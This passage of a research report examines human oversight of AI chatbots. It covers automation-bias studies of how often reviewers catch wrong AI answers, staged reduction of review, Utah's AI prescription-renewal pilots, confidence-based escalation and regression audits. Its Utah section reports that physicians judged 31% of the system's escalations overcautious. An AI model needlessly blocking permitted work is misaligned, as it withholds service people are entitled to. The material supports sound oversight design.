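Experience in medicine also suggests that approvers may not save much time by starting from a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Many felt the drafts lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

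### Automation bias in controlled studies

Automation bias, or accepting an automated tool's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, calls them errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool did not flag. For example, an operator commits an error of commission by lowering the pressure because of a chatbot's wrong answer, and an error of omission by purging the machine without a face shield because the answer didn't mention one.

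The closest study to having an expert approve each chatbot answer before it is sent is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

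For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error. The average was also about 13, so the errors must have been almost equally hard to catch, and a single subtle one can't explain the result. But four errors are too few to represent all the mistakes a chatbot can make. After the test, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

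| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice, so they understate the effect of a wrong answer. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the raw gap of 14.4 points in leading diagnoses came entirely from the three cases with faulty advice. The gap on those three would then be about 29 points, and doctors given the faulty advice would have reached the right diagnosis roughly 62% of the time. Some doctors may not have opened the advice, so this figure only approximates how often they caught the errors.

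The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations left them less accurate than they had been without any.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

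### Studies that found less of it

Some experiments report much lower figures, though not all of them measure the same thing. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of a public sample and 3.9% of US military cadets followed incorrect advice. The 9.0% is 143 of the whole sample of 1,592, which appears to include people who received correct advice, so it doesn't mean that participants caught 91% of the wrong advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. At a plant, rejecting correct advice would waste time and produce scrap, and operators might stop using the chatbot.

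*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) has a similar complication. Pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the experts' catch rate must have been below 93%, but the percentage doesn't show how far below.

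Automation bias may also be weaker when experts do familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four studies without automation bias used experts on realistic tasks, and so did three that found only weak evidence of it. (The survey's subtotals for the nine add up to ten, so the counts are approximate.)

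However, Biro and colleagues' doctors were experts doing a familiar task, and they missed two thirds of the errors. They may have been less careful than usual because no real patient would read the replies. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of real care in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, a much lower miss rate than in the message simulation. The mistake still led to unnecessary treatment in 10% of cases.

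### A measurement from a factory

No published study seems to report how often engineers, technicians or operators catch a chatbot's wrong answers. The closest figure comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), which studied visual inspection at a Siemens factory. Workers had 35 minutes to check electronic products for missing, wrong or faulty components, and they saw an AI prediction for each product. Some also saw a heatmap of where the AI had located the suspected defect. The workers made 9,600 assessments in total.

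The heatmaps helped workers catch errors. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions, and workers without them overruled 86.4%.

These workers could compare each prediction with what they saw. An operator who asks which pressure to use can't see the right answer on the machine, and may only discover a mistake when the next part is made. The Siemens figures are therefore probably too high for most troubleshooting questions. They may be more accurate for questions the operator can check by looking, such as whether a hose is connected to the right port.

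### How many wrong answers get through

Suppose the moulding assistant gives 1,000 answers and 3% are wrong. If reviewers catch two thirds of the 30 wrong answers, they miss ten. The table shows the same calculation with measured catch rates.

| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 67% | 20 | 10 |
| Doctors editing draft messages | 33% | 10 | 20 |
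| Clinicians reading heart traces | 75% | 22 or 23 | 7 or 8 |
| Siemens workers without heatmaps | 86.4% | 26 | 4 |
| Siemens workers with heatmaps | 96.9% | 29 | 1 |

If reviewers catch wrong answers at the rate the doctors did, twice as many get through as in the assumed case. A plant that has not measured its reviewers' catch rate would be unwise to assume they catch two thirds of wrong answers, because doctors missed two thirds of the errors when they edited written drafts, a task much like checking a chatbot's answers.

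### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In these calculations, the catch rate stays the same however many answers are wrong. In practice, it probably falls as errors become rarer, because someone who finds nothing wrong for days has little reason to keep checking carefully. A reviewer reads an average of 33 answers for each wrong one at a 3% error rate, but 333 at 0.3%, which takes about 22 hours at four minutes per answer.

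Even a reviewer who never tires should stop fewer answers as the chatbot improves. Suppose each answer makes a more or less suspicious impression, which we can express as a score. Scores for correct answers average 0 and scores for wrong answers average 2. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap. If passing a wrong answer costs ten times as much as stopping a correct one, the reviewer keeps the total cost lowest by stopping every answer with a score above

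1 + ½ × ln[(1 − e) / (10 × e)]

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong. When e is small, an answer that looks odd is probably still correct, so the reviewer needs stronger grounds to stop it. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Catch rate | Wrong answers that pass | Correct answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 14 of 200 | 235 |
| 3% | 66% | 10 of 30 | 55 |
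| 0.3% | 23% | 2 of 3 | 3 |

In this invented example, cutting the error rate from 20% to 3% only reduces the wrong answers that pass review from 14 to 10. Real reviewers don't calculate a threshold, but they may well learn a similar one from experience. CISA and ASD's ACSC touch on the same problem when they tell companies to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

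In the medical studies, errors made up 22% of the drafts in the message simulation, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions, and half of the altered advice in Pakistan. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in a plant where only 3% of answers are wrong than they did in these studies.

Reviewers should be far more cautious with answers that could injure someone. If passing a wrong answer is 1,000 times as bad as stopping a correct one, and 0.3% of answers are wrong, the best threshold catches 94% of the wrong answers but also stops a third of the correct ones. This would cause about 620 unnecessary stops a year for questions about cleaning and mould changes, which a plant might accept, but about 6,200 if the threshold applied to all 19,000 permitted questions.

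### Whether people and AI do better together

The catch rate doesn't show whether the person and the machine make better decisions together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores.

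| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The result depends on the person's own skill, as two tasks from one experiment show. People classified bird images correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust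 the AI.

An experienced setter would then be a useful reviewer of the moulding assistant, but a temporary worker might overrule good advice as often as bad. This is a problem because the chatbot is meant to help inexperienced staff, who read its answers at the press.

The averages come from experiments with very different results, and the search for studies ended before most people had used a chatbot at work. About 85% of the results concern choices between fixed options, whereas a chatbot writes free text. The analysis also combines measures such as accuracy and quality, and does not report injuries separately. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop the few answers that would hurt someone.

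### A system that waits for a doctor's approval

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical dialogue system AMIE in which a doctor must approve the final message to the patient before it is sent. g-AMIE asks patients about their symptoms but must not give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A separate module checks each message and rewrites any that breaks this rule. After the conversation, g-AMIE drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A supervising doctor reads both next to the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up.

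Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career doctors and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked under the same rules as g-AMIE. The 20 supervising doctors, who were more experienced, did not know whether g-AMIE or a person had written the notes. Another 19 doctors rated the results.

The approval step largely worked as intended. Raters found no conversation in which g-AMIE had definitely given individual medical advice, though 10% contained possible advice. The supervising doctors approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Raters judged the overall quality after review favourably in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 35.0% for the early-career doctors and 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

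Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text. The consultation times come from an earlier study, so this is not a randomised comparison. The supervising doctors found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

The study provides much weaker evidence that the doctors improved the answers. Their edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses more appropriate in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and less appropriate in 13. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios according to an automated rating, so there was room for improvement. Vedadi and colleagues say the doctors consistently corrected invented details in the notes, but they base this on reading the edits and don't report what share of these details the doctors caught. They also suspect that the usual standards for judging notes may not suit text written by AI, in which case the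 raters may have undervalued some edits.

The supervising doctors didn't know which notes came from a machine, so the study can't show how much they would trust a system they knew to be AI. A plant's approver would know the answers came from AI, and might read less carefully after a few hundred good ones.

A later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), tested AMIE in a real clinic under live supervision. It reports that the supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many dangerous replies they would have caught, because there may have been none.

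### Showing the source

A cited passage should help reviewers catch a wrong answer if reading it is much easier than working out the answer themselves. Explanations reduce over-reliance in that situation but can increase it in others, according to *Trusting the Tool*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is hard to verify. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference on average.

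The Siemens heatmaps worked well, perhaps because they showed workers exactly where to look. A link that opens the manual at the right line might have a similar effect, while a list of seven pages probably would not. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested cited passages in a chatbot.

Even a careful comparison can miss errors. If the chatbot cites the manual for a different press, its answer will match the page and still be wrong. The chatbot should therefore display the machine's name and the whole procedure, including the warnings, so that the operator can notice a mismatch or a missing step. CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an open question whether tools that explain an AI system's decisions are adequate for industrial control.

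### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers can write down their own judgement before they see the chatbot's. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. On the moulding floor, the operator could enter the suspected cause and whether to raise or lower the setting, and the software would then highlight any difference from the chatbot's answer.

The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* judged each case before seeing the AI's estimate. In 67 assessments they then changed their judgment to side with the AI, and 38 of these changes were for the worse. The study didn't compare them with experts who saw the AI's estimate immediately, so judging first may still have prevented some mistakes.

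Judging first suits approvers and the second person on a dangerous step better than new staff, because an operator with no idea what is wrong will have nothing useful to write.

### Warnings from other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of automatic warnings. Seventy-two doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each case. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings used for the traffic light.

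Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Other models may also detect deliberate errors more easily than a chatbot's own mistakes, which those models might share. If they do, the traffic light could be green for a wrong answer, and the operator might trust that answer more.

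### Planting errors during normal work

The medical studies used planted errors only to measure reviewers, but the threshold calculation suggests that planting errors could also make reviewers more careful. Suppose planting adds 20 wrong answers to every 1,000 that an approver reads. If 3% of the real answers are wrong, the best catch rate rises from 66% to 75%. If 0.3% are wrong, it rises from 23% to 61%, but the approver also stops about 41 correct answers per 1,000 instead of 3.

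Planting errors should therefore help most when the chatbot is already good. It would also let the plant measure its own catch rate. After 19,000 answers, the approver would have read 380 planted errors, enough to estimate that rate to within about five percentage points.

The software must remove every planted wrong answer after the approver has decided, whether or not they caught it. The method therefore suits chatbots whose answers a person approves before they are sent, but not those used by operators at a running press, where a missed planted answer could hurt someone. Operators can practise on a simulator instead.

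### Limiting the workload

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research from aviation, medicine and the military in which people were especially likely to skip their own checks when their mental load was high. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without time pressure, but their errors were larger under time pressure.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If a plant's approvers have to write a new answer every time they reject one, they will probably reject too few. A single button that passes the question to an expert would remove that extra work.

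None of these studies tested a limit on reviews per hour. At four minutes each, an approver can read at most 15 answers an hour without a break. If more arrive, the approver has to read faster or let operators wait, so the plant should decide in advance which questions can wait.

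## Reducing review in stages and testing again after changes

Few plants could have an expert approve every answer for long. In a staged release, the plant introduces the system in steps and reduces human review only when results meet a threshold it set in advance.

### Four stages for a plant

The limits below are invented but follow the pass mark used earlier. Severe errors here include answering a hazardous question that the assistant should refuse.

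| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Event that sends the assistant back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software records the answers, and operators don't see them | Experts score 300 answers to real questions, with at least 95% correct and no severe errors | A failure restarts the count after repairs |
| 2. An expert approves every answer before the operator sees it | 500 answers in a row without a severe error, and approvers catch at least 80% of planted errors | A severe error returns it to stage 1 |
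| 3. An expert approves all answers on cleaning and mould changes, and reads a random 10% of the rest afterwards | Six monthly samples in a row with at least 95% correct and no severe errors | A severe error returns that subject to stage 2, and repeated low scores return the whole assistant |
| 4. Experts audit 100 random answers a month | None, because this is the last stage | The same events as in stage 3 |

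Developers often call stage 1 shadow mode. It tests the assistant on real questions without risk. However, operators have no reason to type questions into a system that doesn't reply, so the plant has to collect the questions elsewhere, for example from calls to the setters. Stage 1 also can't show how the assistant handles follow-up questions.

Stage 2 takes less work than it might seem. At 19,000 permitted questions a year, 500 would arrive in about ten days, and approving the answers would take 33 hours. But the plant might not change a mould or a resin in those ten days, so it should also set a minimum number of answers for each subject.

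At four minutes per answer, review would take about 240 hours a year in stage 3 and 80 in stage 4. The plant may choose never to go beyond stage 3 for cleaning and mould changes. If one answer in 500 were a severe error, the assistant would make about three such errors a month, and a random audit of 100 answers would have only an 18% chance of including at least one.

A rule for returning the system to fuller review must also allow for chance variation in audit scores. An assistant with a true accuracy of 97% will score below 95% in about one monthly audit in twelve, so a plant that reacted to every low score would often restore full review unnecessarily. Requiring two low scores in five audits cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 6% in any five months. If accuracy fell to 90%, there would be an 89% chance that the next two audits would both be low.

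Factories use a similar rule for physical goods. Under ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting batches by sampling, inspectors switch to stricter inspection if two of five consecutive batches fail, and return to normal after five consecutive batches pass. They can also switch to lighter inspection after a long good record. The comparison is limited because inspectors can measure a part, but an expert may miss a fault when reading a chatbot's answer.

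No company in nuclear power, aviation, energy or manufacturing seems to have published the results that led it to reduce review of a chatbot. The best-documented staged release is in medicine.

### Utah's pilot of prescription renewals

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary waivers of state rules. One of them, the telehealth company Doctronic, is testing a system that renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

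The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the plan. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although "Draft" remains in its title. The patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or bottle. The software checks the details against a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

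In phase one, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two the system sends renewals itself, and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three they review 5–10% each month.

The original agreement required full advance review for the first 250 patients in total, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The state later changed the rule to match. Each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions, and only with the state's approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

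The change matters because 250 mixed prescriptions might include many for blood pressure and hardly any blood thinners.

Utah has since approved other pilots with clearer passing thresholds. Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines, and Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels without requiring an earlier prescription. The Legion figures come from a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and Nolla's patient numbers come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

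| Pilot | All reviewed before sending | All reviewed after sending | Later review | Agreement required with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per medication group | 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% |

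Legion's first mark allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. With four, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate is 96.0% to 99.4%, so a pass would not prove that the rate is above 98%.

The state has also specified that a severe adverse event or critical failure pauses the automatic route in Nolla's system and restores physician review of every case. Under Doctronic's agreement, the state can demand a repair plan or end the pilot, but the three phases include no automatic return to full review.

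### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for Doctronic's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overcautious.

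Doctronic's 91% is below both Legion's and Nolla's pass marks, though the companies handle different medicines and may count disagreements differently. TechTarget doesn't report how many cases the 91% is based on. If it came from 100 recommendations, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from 84% to 95%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. It also reports that a second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and that at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. This second figure favors the system, because a second opinion sought only after a refusal can only raise the approval rate.

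The reviewers also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might approve the renewal without knowing there was a problem.

State of Utah officials report in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, that physicians agree with the system as often as with each other. The comparison is useful, but the slides give no figures. They also mention that an independent evaluation has begun.

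After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and risk ratings for the disagreements ranged from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, although the state thinks its safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

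All these results come from phase one, when a physician had to approve every renewal. They can help the state decide whether to try phase two, but they can't show what happens when the system sends renewals by itself.

### Objections from physicians

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, even though the agreement included a promise to share test results with it. It argued on medical grounds that each renewal needs clinical judgement, because a patient can otherwise stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

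The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Pilot* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan. This is a reasonable defence of phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office, and the state has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list.

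The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without clear, independently validated evidence of safety and effectiveness. Agreement rates reported by the company's own physicians would not meet that standard.

TechTarget also reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford University, who is on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warns that once an AI system is in use, its supplier may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic's proposal promises regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings, but its phases do not restart after an update.

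### Sending only some answers to an expert

In selective escalation, the system sends only uncertain or high-severity answers to an expert and releases the rest. The system needs a confidence score, which can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, from a second model, or from asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. The plant chooses a threshold, and the system sends answers that score below it to the expert.

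The threshold sets a trade-off between expert time and errors. In this invented example, 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the expert corrects every wrong answer they receive.

| Share escalated | Expert hours | Wrong answers escalated | Wrong answers released | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 10% | 7 | 18 | 22 | 2.4% |
| 20% | 13 | 26 | 14 | 1.8% |
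| 40% | 27 | 33 | 7 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 67 | 40 | 0 | No answers released unread |

Escalating the least certain 20% of answers stops 26 wrong answers, compared with about eight for a random 20%. Reading another 200 answers stops only seven more. Real experts miss some errors, so more wrong answers would get through than the table shows.

The Utah percentages give a rough idea of how well one real system does this. Converted to 1,000 requests, they look like this.

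| | Physician saw no need to hold the renewal | Physician wanted more information or agreed with escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System recommended renewal** | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| **System escalated** | 87 | 193 | 280 |

The system escalated 193 of the 258 requests (75%) that physicians thought needed attention. It missed the other 65, which would have gone to the pharmacy without the review in phase one. If only the 3% of recommendations that neither physician approved count as misses, the system missed about 22. Neither figure measures injuries, because a physician who wanted a laboratory result might have approved the renewal after seeing the result.

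The main weakness of selective escalation is that wrong answers can have high confidence scores. If the moulding assistant has only an outdated manual, it may give the same wrong lubrication interval every time, and a second model using that manual may give it too. Lowering the threshold won't help much, because these answers score as well as correct ones. Answers on dangerous subjects should therefore go to an expert whatever their score. The software that recognises those subjects needs its own test, since operators may ask about them in words that don't sound dangerous.

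### What a statistical guarantee covers

Some methods guarantee a limit on the error rate among released answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents one that uses examples with known answers to choose the confidence threshold. The user sets the highest acceptable error rate and the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. On a standard image-recognition test, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability, while the system answered for almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the system's five best guesses.

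Suppose a plant applies the same idea to the moulding assistant. It fixes a threshold in advance, and experts find four errors in 400 answers above it. The observed error rate is 1%, but the plant can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 2.3%. If it instead tries ten thresholds on the same answers and picks the best, that threshold may look better than it is by chance. To remain 95% confident overall, the plant can allow each threshold's limit only a 0.5% chance of being too low, which raises the limit for the same result to about 3.1%.

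The guarantee holds only if future questions are independent draws from the same mix as the test questions, the experts' scores are correct, and the chatbot and its confidence score stay the same. A new resin, a different group of users or a model update can break these assumptions, and the calculation does not detect such changes.

The limit is also an average over all released answers, so a plant that wants a guarantee for hydraulics has to run the calculation on hydraulics questions alone.

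### Changes that require a new test

Earlier results apply to the system, documents and users that the plant tested. The table suggests how much testing to repeat when one of them changes.

| Change | What to test again | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the language model | All fixed test questions, the held-back questions and any LLM judge | Stage 1 |
| New instructions, search settings or tools | All fixed test questions | Stage 2 |
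| Revised manual | Questions that rely on the changed passages | Stage 2 for those subjects |
| New machine | New questions and gold answers for that machine | Stage 1 for that machine |
| New group of users | A trial with that group | Stage 2 for that group |

A provider can update a model without changing the product's name, so the plant may not notice the first kind of change. The plant should ask for a fixed, dated version and record that version with every answer. Its contract with the chatbot's supplier can also require notice of changes, which would address part of Mello's concern.

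A plant can use a fixed model version only until the provider retires it, and after that it can't go back if the replacement fails. It should start testing the replacement months before the retirement date, with the old model still answering operators and the new one running in shadow mode. If the new model isn't ready in time, operators will have to use the printed troubleshooting table until it is. A plant that runs an openly available model on its own computers can avoid forced retirement, but has to maintain the model itself.

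When a manual is revised, testers also need to check that the old edition is no longer in the search system. If both editions remain, the chatbot may cite the new one in one answer and the old one in another.

A new group of users, such as temporary summer workers, may not need new gold answers, but they may differ in how they word questions and how well they notice errors.

### Fixed questions, monthly audits and user reports

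A regression set is a fixed set of questions that the developer reruns after every change to check whether any answers have become worse. The developer should compare the old and new answers one by one, because the total score can stay the same even when there are new errors. For example, if both versions answer 480 of 500 questions correctly, the new version may have fixed 12 old errors and made 12 new ones, one of which may be an instruction to reach past a machine guard.

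Experts can save time by reading only the answers that changed in substance. Any new severe error should block the update, whatever the overall score. The plant should add each confirmed error from real use to the test set, along with a few rewordings of the question to test whether the developer fixed the underlying fault or only the answer to the original wording.

The regression set contains only known problems, so experts also need to audit recent conversations each month. They should sample at random from all released answers, not just those that drew complaints. They can also check a smaller sample of answers that an LLM judge has flagged, but the plant should report those results separately because flagged answers will contain more errors than usual. Auditors should also read some refusals and escalations, since operators may go back to guessing if the chatbot has become too cautious.

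User reports arrive faster than audit findings and can reveal situations that no expert thought of. A report button should record the conversation, the machine, the manual edition and the model version so someone can reproduce the answer.

But people report only the errors they notice. An operator is unlikely to report a missing warning they never knew existed, or a wrong lubrication interval if the press doesn't fail until three months later. The absence of serious incident reports in Utah has the same limitation, because a patient may not connect a side effect with a renewal from weeks before.

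Audits can show roughly how many errors users don't report. Suppose the moulding assistant gives 1,583 answers a month, an audit finds 3 of 100 wrong, and users report five errors. The audit suggests about 47 wrong answers, so users reported roughly one in nine. This estimate is imprecise, since the interval around 3% corresponds to between 16 and 134 wrong answers, but a year of audits would narrow it. Without the audits, a drop from five reports to two could mean that the chatbot had improved or that operators had stopped bothering to report its mistakes.
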